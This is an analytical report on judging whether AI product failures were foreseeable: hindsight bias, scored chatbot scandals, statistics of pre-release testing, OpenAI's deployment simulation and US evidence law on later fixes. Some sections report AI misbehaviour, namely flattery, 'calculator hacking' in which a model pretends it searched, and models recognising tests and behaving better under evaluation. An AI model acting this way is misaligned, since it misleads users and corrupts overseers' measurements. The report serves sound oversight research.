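Telling people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work. In the flood study, the judge reminded one group that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and told them to imagine other ways events might have gone, and their verdicts barely changed. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about warnings, but suggests that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the earlier experiments that reduced the bias, people had to give reasons why something else might have happened or list facts that supported other outcomes. A rater's form could therefore require two written reasons why the launch might have gone well.

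Another common safeguard is to admit only documents from before the decision. *Use of Diagnostic Imaging Modalities in Modern Screening, Diagnostics and Management*, a consensus statement on breast cancer, recommends that experts in lawsuits over missed diagnoses form an opinion only on the information available at the time. The rule keeps out later discoveries and self-serving memories. But it can't be enough on its own, because in Fischhoff's experiments everyone read the same description of the events leading up to the outcome, and those who knew the outcome still judged it differently.

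The better remedy is to use raters who do not know what happened. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest this for expert witnesses, who could receive only the information the defendant had. For an AI product, an investigator would give raters documents from before the launch and a list of possible hazards, without revealing which one led to the scandal. The other hazards would be decoys that someone could reasonably have raised at the time but that never happened.

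Decoys also correct for companies that list every possible risk. Suppose a company has written about 40 risks in similar detail. If the hazard that caused the scandal scores 3 and nine decoys from the same list also average 3, nothing in the documents singled out the real hazard. If a second company's real hazard scores 5 while its decoys average 1, the documents pointed clearly towards it. Investigators should not use as a decoy any hazard that the company removed before launch, because someone may have prevented it by heeding the warning.

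The nearest evidence for decoys comes from fingerprint analysis. Examiners normally compare a crime-scene print with one suspect's print, and other details of the case can sway them. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* tested adding prints known not to match, as a police line-up includes people known to be innocent. This consistently reduced the effect of suggestive information on novices. Matching two prints is simpler than judging whether a company should have expected a harm, so the result supports trying decoys but doesn't show how well they would work on company records.

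Medical trials show how easily blinding can fail. In a British trial of prostate cancer screening, a committee decided causes of death from written summaries that were supposed to hide whether a man was in the screening group. According to *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death*, even the timing and order of his tests gave clues. After the organisers made the summaries more uniform, the share of cases in which reviewers could not tell the group rose from 33% to 45% for screened men and from 30% to 48% for the others. In a company's file, 30 emails about one hazard and two about each of the others would be an obvious clue.

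Investigators can't just cut the 30 emails to two, because the number may be real evidence of concern, but they can make sure their own search didn't create the difference. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that blinded assessors are not enough if someone who knows the answer has prepared the material. So the people who collect the documents should not know the outcome either, and they should spend the same amount of time searching for each hazard.

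Hiding the outcome from raters doesn't work for a famous case, because a rater who follows the news will recognise GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's altered photographs. For prominent products, researchers could instead score a list of hazards at launch, save the scores and wait to see which hazards occur. They would need to do this for many launches, most of which would cause no scandal.

Unfair judgements also affect what companies do beforehand. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that auditors who expect biased judges will probably take more care than is worthwhile. An AI developer in the same position might delay a useful product to run tests that no reasonable person would have demanded.

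### The eleven cases scored

The table gives the score for each case from chat, image and video models. Each cut-off date is the release date of the product, feature or update that caused the problem. The last column counts from the outcry that preceded the fix, because some earlier notices, such as the forum post about Bing's chatbot, were also public.

| Case | Warnings | Rule | Incidents | Rivals | Test | Total | Latency from first notice | Latency from public complaint |
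|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, altered photographs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | About 7 months | 7 days |
| GPT-4o, flattery | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | A month or more | At most 3 days |
| Meta AI, romantic chat with children | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | At most 2 weeks | Rules changed before the outcry |
| Sora 2, Martin Luther King Jr. | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Unknown | 8 to 16 days |
| Bing Chat, threats | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 86 days | At most 10 days |
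| Sora 2, copyrighted characters | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Unknown | At most 3 days, to an announcement |
| Sora 2, living performers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Seedance 2.0, films and actors | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Unknown | Days, to a promise |
| Grok, antisemitic posts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | At most 16 hours | At most 16 hours |
| Copilot Designer, violent and sexual images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 3 months | At most 2 days |
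| Gemini, historical pictures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 2 days | About 2 days |

Some of these scores depend on debatable choices. Grok's image editor gets 1 for rivals, not 2, because Reuters tested the other chatbots only after the scandal. GPT-4o gets 2 for tests because a sycophancy test had existed since 2022 and OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had been uneasy. Someone who doubted that the older test would have caught this kind of flattery could fairly give it 1. Copilot Designer scores 0 because Shane Jones raised his concerns after the launch. If the question were whether Microsoft should have acted by early March 2024, his reports would add 2 points.

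A low total does not mean the harm was unforeseeable. Grok's antisemitic posts were a foreseeable kind of harm, but they score only 2, mostly because little is publicly known about xAI's internal discussions before that update. OpenAI scores higher partly because it published its principles and its former staff talked to reporters. The scoring started from published accounts of what went wrong, so hindsight has probably raised some scores. Some scores would also rise if documents that remain private were released.

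### Whether speed and foreseeability move together

The cases show no clear relation between the score and how quickly companies responded after the public complaint. Google paused the Gemini feature, which scores 0, in about two days, while xAI took seven days to respond to complaints about Grok's photo editing, which scores 7. Every first fix with a known date came within 16 days of the outcry, so there is little variation to explain, partly because of the selection bias in well-known cases.

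Companies seem to have taken longer to fix harms that were more foreseeable, counting from first notice. Seven cases have at least a rough date for first notice. Across them, the rank correlation between foreseeability and delay is about 0.4, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Leaving out Copilot Designer raises the correlation to 0.77, and leaving out Grok's photo editing lowers it almost to zero. With only seven cases, it would have to reach about 0.79 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

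The method also creates part of the relation, because an early warning both raises the score and lengthens the latency measured from first notice. If nobody had found the forum post from November 2022, Bing Chat would score 1 instead of 3, and its latency might fall from 86 days to ten or fewer, even though Microsoft would have behaved in exactly the same way.

The eleven cases are not independent either. Four involve OpenAI, two xAI and two Microsoft, so most of the table reflects the habits of three companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent cases, drawn from a list of complaints that includes those the companies ignored. When measuring latency from first notice, they would also need to leave warnings out of the score, because otherwise the same email could affect both measures.

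## Measuring what a pre-release test would have found

Written records can show what people expected of a product, but often not whether a test would have exposed the fault, because the company may never have run one. To find out, somebody has to test the released version. Whether a test finds a fault depends mainly on how often the model fails and how many requests the testers send.

### The chance of seeing a failure

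The failure rate, p, is the share of requests of a given kind to which the model responds with the harmful behaviour. If p is 1%, a single request has a 99% chance of getting an acceptable answer, and two independent requests have a 98% chance (0.99 × 0.99) of both getting one. For n independent requests, the chance that every answer is acceptable is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, which is the chance that the test shows the behaviour at least once, is therefore

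1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 test requests of some kind, and after release users send 10 million requests of that kind a day.

| Failure rate | Chance that the test shows a failure | Failures users meet each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Above 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10 |

Common and rare faults alike could cause an outcry on the day of release, since one screenshot is enough, and the company might respond to each with the same edit to the system prompt that afternoon. But only a fault that appears in about 1 in 100 requests would have been cheap to find before release. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs about 300 requests at that rate, 30,000 at 1 in 10,000 and 3 million at 1 in a million. If each request costs five cents to run and grade, those tests cost $15, $1,500 and $150,000.

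Testers often need to know what they can conclude from a test that showed no failures. Statisticians use the rule of three: if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were exactly 3/n, n trials would produce no failures only about 5% of the time, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. A test of 1,000 requests with no failures therefore puts the rate below about 0.3%. At 10 million requests a day, a rate close to that limit would still mean about 30,000 failures daily.

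Drug regulators already rely on this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The review also warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. Because 3/n is only an upper limit, critics of an AI company can't treat it as an estimate of how often the model failed.

Commonly used public tests of AI safety are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect result 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests, but the largest set in the paper's review had 2,100.

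Some published zeros are hard to interpret because the developer doesn't give the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. A bare "0%" might include a few failures, since 0.4% rounds to zero. The paper can't show how common such reporting is, because it examines so few results.

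### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the requests users will send. In practice, testers often send variations on a few ideas, which makes a test less likely to find a failure than the formula implies. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. A test of 1,000 different prompts, chosen at random, will almost certainly include one that fails. If the test instead sends 10 random prompts 100 times each, the chance of including one that fails is only 9.6%.

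Sending each prompt only once can also mislead, because a model's answers vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares the verdict from a single answer to each prompt with the majority verdict from 20 answers, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The two verdicts differed for about 7.5% of prompts, and taking three answers instead of one reduced this to about 5%.

Counting rare harmful answers can change a test's result much more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open models without trying to get around their safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B picked the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the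 safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A user who sends a request once may never see such an answer. But a popular chatbot receives many similar requests, and some users keep trying until one works.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In February 2025, researchers mostly at Anthropic published an early method for estimating risks that a test is too small to reveal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. A request that the model refuses every time in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Testers can measure this probability even when they haven't seen a failure.

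The method then estimates how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests. The most dangerous of 1,000 requests will usually have a higher elicitation probability than the most dangerous of 100. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare events such as record floods, suggests that this increase follows a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

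The logarithm of the worst elicitation probability therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests produces the failure one time in 10^6, and the worst of 1,000 one time in 10^4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will produce the failure about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer who has never seen the model fail would then have reason to expect that someone will soon find a request that makes it fail fairly often.

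Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Their forecasts for the single worst request were that close in 72% of cases across all the test sizes they tried. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure a developer. The method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

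A developer can still use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten as a warning, but it is weak evidence of exactly what a company should have known. The line depends on only ten requests, so an unusual sample can change its slope. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less work than judging whole answers. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real users change their approach when they learn what works.

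Later methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers, then sample from it. They correct for the shift when counting the answers, so an answer that the unsafe version writes 100 times as often as the original counts for a hundredth as much. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

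In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate how rare a model's severe answers are by only sending prompts and reading the answers. Their method finds the prompts with the more severe results, generates similar ones, and repeats this, tracking how rare each step is. It can produce an estimate from as few as 200 answers. So far, they have applied it to answers that are far too long or repetitive, using artificial prompts, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. To estimate that, testers need prompts like those users send.

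### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation takes its requests from users. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model already in service, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
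4. Have a grader model with fixed instructions count each known kind, and use that kind's share of the answers as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, encouragement of emotional dependence and lies about tool use.

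For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been released by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results couldn't have influenced the new forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models. If 10 in 100,000 answers actually showed a behaviour, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

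The simulation was best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, built from difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. For GPT-5.4, neither the March forecasts nor the revised ones clearly beat a prediction that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. That prediction was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely moved.

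Two of the misses are relevant to whether a company could rely on such forecasts. The first was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had run a search. The revised forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. The second was for emotional reliance, where the forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, close to the previous model's rate of 12.6. The real rate was 32.1, about two and a half times the previous model's, so a manager who relied on the forecast would have had no warning of the increase.

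Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates but didn't for some behaviours. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences. One likely cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the one serving users, which they say they have since fixed.

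Calculator hacking was the study's only new discovery. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not been looking for it before that release. When the researchers used older conversations to simulate the launch of GPT-5.1, the automated search found it. This suggests that OpenAI could have found the fault before release, but we can't tell from one fairly common behaviour how many rarer ones the search would miss.

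### What a simulation cannot see

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations. Developers therefore still need testers who deliberately try to cause the worst failures.

Old conversations are also of little use for testing a new feature. Nobody had asked an OpenAI product to put a friend's cameo in a video before the Sora app existed, so there were no such requests to replay. However, people had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs for months before xAI added photo editing, so a replay of those requests would have included the hazard. Williams and colleagues tested their method only on text, and an image version would need graders that could recognise an altered photograph of a real person.

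Users may also change their habits after a release, and old conversations can't reflect that. The simulation generates one answer at a time, and the earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model, so it could miss behavior that builds up as the new model responds to its own earlier answers. In the 20-turn conversations of *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ChatGPT-4o's suggestions to seek outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent until near the end. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but it didn't noticeably improve their forecasts.

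The list of behaviours also matters, and none of its 20 categories is flattery. The closest two are emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs, but a model could praise every bad business plan it received without falling into either. The search for new misbehaviour might catch this if the model doing the search classified excessive praise as a fault.

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are harder still to simulate. An agent may edit files or send messages, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To check the realism, they showed a judge model a real session beside a simulated one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of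 the time. They then let the simulating model consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Coding sessions leave unusually complete records, so it may be harder to do the same for an agent that books travel or answers email.

### A version for outsiders

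Private conversations are the best material for a simulation, and only the developer has them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to earlier OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of answers.

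Forecasts from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, were less accurate than those from private data but still useful. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests using WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use.

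Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal that the model knew a statement was false. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the results for concealed uncertainty became much worse. The larger weakness was in tasks done by agents, where errors for six related kinds of misbehaviour were about 37 times larger than for the others, probably because the old conversations are short and include few such tasks.

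### Models that recognise a test

A fault can look rarer than it is when a model recognises a test and behaves better. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real requests but recognises 90% of test requests and always behaves well on those. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.1%, and the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 test requests falls from above 99.9% to 63%. OpenAI has acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

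Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2. The table shows their results for real conversations, simulated conversations, and two kinds of traditional test, one for scheming (secretly working against instructions) and one for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating).

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
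| A second copy of the model, when asked, called it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasoned about how others would oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Ordinary tests of ability, such as maths and coding problems, were just as recognisable. The second copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of them as tests, often relying on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Some of its mistakes about real conversations were understandable, because users sometimes try out a chatbot's abilities or paste in their homework.

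The first row shows whether GPT-5.2 could spot a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted. The other rows come closer to measuring unprompted noticing, but they leave out cases where the model noticed a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Still, the gap between traditional tests and replayed conversations is so large on every measure that testers who want a realistic failure rate have good reason to use real conversations.

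The simulated figures are slightly lower than the real ones. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggests that tool errors and other surprises make a model suspicious, and that a simulation without realistic tools contains fewer such surprises. If so, a more realistic simulation might make the model suspicious slightly more often.

### The retrospective test

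Within days of the GPT-4o rollback, a former leader of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. Writing as sjadler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he thought that OpenAI should definitely have had such a test but saw that this left the question of its results open. A retrospective test would answer it. Outsiders would run a plausible pre-release test on the version that caused the complaints and report the chance that it would have revealed the fault. The procedure could be as follows:

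1. The company keeps the released version, including its system prompt, filters and settings, and also the version it replaced.
2. Several test designers, who do not know what went wrong, each write a test. They may use only what the developer could have known at release and a budget that was normal at the time.
3. Outsiders run the tests on both versions through the product that users had.
4. Where a designer's test covers the hazard that led to the complaints, the outsiders send many more requests of the same kind to measure the failure rate accurately.
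5. They publish the failure rate, the share of designers who covered the hazard and the detection probability for several sizes of test.

Like the raters of written records, the designers should not know about the scandal, and any replayed conversations must date from before the release. WildChat is old, but its conversations ended in May 2024, so they can't contain anything users learned from the chatbot failures of 2025.

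Suppose 10 designers each write a test, and three of the tests each include about 500 requests that cover the hazard. The outsiders then send 3,000 more such requests and see 12 failures, a rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a test with 500 such requests would have shown at least one failure about 87% of the time. Because 12 failures is a small number, the plausible range for that estimate is about 64% to 97%. Since only three of the ten designers tested for the hazard, the overall chance that a reasonable developer would have found the fault is about 26%.

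A report should give the two parts of that calculation separately. The 26% applies to a company that had no particular reason to think of the hazard. If a memo had warned the company, a reasonable developer would have tested for the hazard, and the relevant figure is 87%. Written records and retrospective tests therefore work best together, since the records show which hazards the company had reason to test for.

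Seeing a common behaviour such as flattery at least once means little, because almost every chatbot flatters someone in 1,000 conversations. The developer needs to know whether the new version does it more, so the outsiders also need to test the version it replaced. If the old version flattered 10% of users with bad business plans and the new one flattered 30%, a comparison with 200 messages for each would almost certainly reveal the increase. If the new rate were 12%, the same comparison would detect the increase only about one time in ten.

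Even if a test had shown a failure, managers might not have acted on it. A company that saw one harmful answer in 500 might have judged the risk acceptable, and for some harms that would be reasonable. The published results should include how many failures a typical test would have shown, so readers can judge whether managers would have taken them seriously.

Existing tests by outsiders only partly show what a pre-release test would have found, because the product they test may differ from the one first released. Reuters' journalists repeatedly asked Grok for sexualised pictures in January 2026, but xAI had already changed the product by then. Testing through the API doesn't reliably solve this problem, since a model can behave differently there. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API.

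The access outsiders need depends on how rare the failure is. At the failure rates in the first two rows, a test has about a 95% chance of showing at least one failure.

| Kind of test | Access needed | Rarest failure it can usefully measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 newly written requests | The preserved product | About 1 in 300 |
| Replay of 100,000 public conversations | The preserved product, preferably with the model's reasoning | About 1 in 33,000 |
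| Replay of private conversations | The company's records from before release | About 1 in 200,000 |
| The sampling method of Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | About 1 in 10,000 for a given request |

The company can keep the weights and its users' conversations on its own computers and let outsiders choose the tests, run them there and take away only the totals. But the outsiders need to confirm that they are testing the right version, for example by checking that it reproduces answers users saved at the time. They also need permission to send thousands of forbidden requests without losing their accounts, and the right to publish the results even if the company dislikes them.

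Some parts of a product can't be preserved completely. A chatbot that searches the web will find different pages a year later, possibly including articles about its own failure. Testers can supply saved pages instead, or switch the search off and report that they did. Either choice may change the failure rate. Testers could get some idea of how much by comparing the test's answers with answers that users saved at the time.

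## Whether courts may treat a later fix as evidence

People who sue an AI company may never get the preserved model needed for a retrospective test. But they can usually show that the company changed its product soon after the complaints, and a jury may find that persuasive. American courts mostly keep evidence of such a change from the jury when a plaintiff offers it to prove fault. English judges decide how much weight to give it, and a new EU law allows courts to consider it but limits what they may conclude from it.

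### Rule 407

Lawyers call a fix a subsequent remedial measure if it follows a harm and would have made that harm less likely. In US federal courts, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* stops a plaintiff from using such a fix to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The judge may admit it for other purposes, such as impeachment (contradicting a witness) or, if the parties dispute the point, proving that a precaution was feasible.

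Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about medicines on 3 March, and the company adds a filter on 10 March. The user can't argue that the filter proves the company was careless. But if the company's lawyers claim that no filter could have caught the advice without ruining the product, the user can point to the one the company added a week later. The user may also be able to use the filter to impeach an engineer who testifies that the company had already done everything possible. Judges have to keep this impeachment exception narrow, because almost any praise of the old product conflicts a little with the decision to change it.

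A company can avoid the feasibility exception by conceding that the fix was feasible. A fast fix proves feasibility best, so the concession removes the plaintiff's best reason for mentioning the fix. The jury then has to judge foreseeability, which is a separate question, from other evidence, such as memos written before release.

Rule 407 limits what a jury hears, not which documents a plaintiff can request before trial. An email chain about the March filter might lead the plaintiff to a warning that somebody sent in January. The rule does not exclude that warning, because it is not a later measure.

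### Weak proof of fault, and the fear of discouraging repairs

The rule has two traditional justifications. The first is that a repair is weak proof of fault, because a careful owner may make changes even after an accident that was nobody's fault. In *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Rly Co*, an English case of 1869, Baron Bramwell said that "people do not furnish evidence against themselves simply by adopting a new plan", and called the opposite view barbarous. A New Hampshire court cited *Hart* in *Aldrich v. Concord & Montreal Railroad* in 1892, and by then nearly all the American state courts that had considered the question agreed.

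A fast fix is only weak evidence that the problem was foreseeable, but it has some value, so the stronger argument for excluding it is that jurors may give it too much weight. Experiments on hindsight bias make this a reasonable worry, especially since a judge's warning barely changed the verdicts in the flood study.

The second justification is that companies will hesitate to repair a product if a jury can treat the repair as evidence against them. There is little evidence for this. A company that leaves a known danger in place risks a worse lawsuit after the next injury, so a sensible lawyer would usually advise making the repair. Software vendors also patched flaws sooner when someone had published them, even though publication exposed the vendors to blame.

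A change in the federal rule could in principle have tested whether the fear of juries discourages repairs. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, explains that federal appeal courts disagreed about whether the rule covered claims that don't require proof of negligence. Most said it did, but the Eighth and Tenth Circuits said it did not, until an amendment settled the matter in 1997. If the fear did discourage repairs, manufacturers should have improved their products more slowly where juries could hear about the improvements. But a manufacturer normally sells the same product throughout the country, so a regional difference would be very hard to detect.

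Fear that a fix will be used as evidence may discourage AI companies from explaining what went wrong more than from fixing it. A company whose chatbot is causing a scandal has strong reasons to change it within days, even if a jury may hear about the change years later, but much less reason to publish an account of the failure.

### California's exception

Strict liability makes a company responsible for harm even if it was not negligent. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares it to the rule that a tiger's owner is responsible for the injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. In a product case, the plaintiff normally has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury.

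California lets juries hear about later repairs in such cases. In November 1964, a vehicle called a Scout plunged 500 feet into a canyon near Mojave, seriously injuring a passenger, who blamed its aluminium gear box. Three years later, the manufacturer began making the gear box from malleable iron, and the jury heard about the change before awarding him $700,000.

The manufacturer based its appeal on section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, which bars the use of later repairs to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld the award by six to one. Justice Mosk reasoned that the section did not apply to strict liability, because the plaintiff did not have to prove negligence or culpable conduct. He also rejected the argument that admitting such evidence would discourage improvements. He reasoned that a company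 making tens of thousands of units would not risk "innumerable additional lawsuits" and a damaged reputation just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial.

Justice Clark argued in dissent that selling a defective product breaches a legal duty and is therefore culpable. He added that manufacturers change products for many reasons, including cost and looks, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes to each new model. His second point applies even more to chatbots, since a company may revise the system prompt several times in a week. Mosk's argument about incentives also applies to chatbots, because a company with millions of users could face many lawsuits if it leaves a fault unfixed.

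*Ault* is still the law in California, and in 1984 the same court applied it to warnings added after an injury. Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence* cites *Ault* for the policy behind the ordinary rule in negligence cases. But trial judges can exclude a later change for other reasons, even when section 1151 does not require it. In a case about a bottle of Almadén sparkling wine, the maker added a warning four years after the accident. It offered to concede that the warning had been feasible, and the judge kept the change from the jury.

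Most American courts are stricter than California's. According to McQuillan, at least 42 states have modelled their evidence codes on the federal rules, with some variations. Minnesota's rule also excludes later measures in strict liability cases, according to notes published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, so a jury there may not hear about a fix that a California jury can.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

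Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. MLex's *OpenAI* lists claims of strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn.

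The parents also allege that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI has reported that more than 100 outside testers worked with successive snapshots of the model for several months. Both could be true if the testers spent most of those months on early snapshots and only a week on the final version.

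This allegation concerns what OpenAI did before the harm, so the rules on later repairs don't exclude it. It is also much better evidence about foreseeability than any later fix. But the parents would have to show that the missing weeks of testing would have exposed the fault. Additional tests using short conversations might have missed it, since OpenAI's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as the company acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit.

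OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the parents sued. It released them on 29 September 2025, which was 34 days after the lawsuit and more than five months after Adam's death. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI made the change while facing a strict liability claim in California, where a jury might hear about it under *Ault*. This is only one case, but the second justification for the rule implies that a company in this position would hesitate to make such a change.

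*What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability*, a law journal article about Meta, suggests how plaintiffs might use such controls. People who claim that a design was defective often have to show that a safer alternative existed, which is difficult when the company keeps its systems secret. The article argues that Meta supplied this evidence by introducing separate accounts for teenagers. It also describes an earlier proposal to make teenagers' accounts private by default, which executives rejected after analysts projected a 1.9% fall in the time adolescents spent on the service. The rejected proposal is the stronger evidence of what Meta knew, and a plaintiff can use it without relying on a later fix.

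The parental controls could receive three different treatments, depending on the claim and the court:

| Claim and court | May a jury treat the controls as proof of fault or defect? |
|---|---|
| Negligence, California state court | No, under section 1151 |
| Strict liability, California state court | Yes, under *Ault*, unless the judge excludes them for another reason |
| Either claim, federal court | No, under Rule 407 |

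If both claims went to trial together in San Francisco, the judge could tell jurors to consider the controls only for the strict liability claim. Jurors might find this hard.

All three rows matter because OpenAI faces cases in both state and federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that at the end of January 2026 a judge ordered the coordination of 13 state lawsuits, including *Raine*. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* calls these the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate lawsuit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

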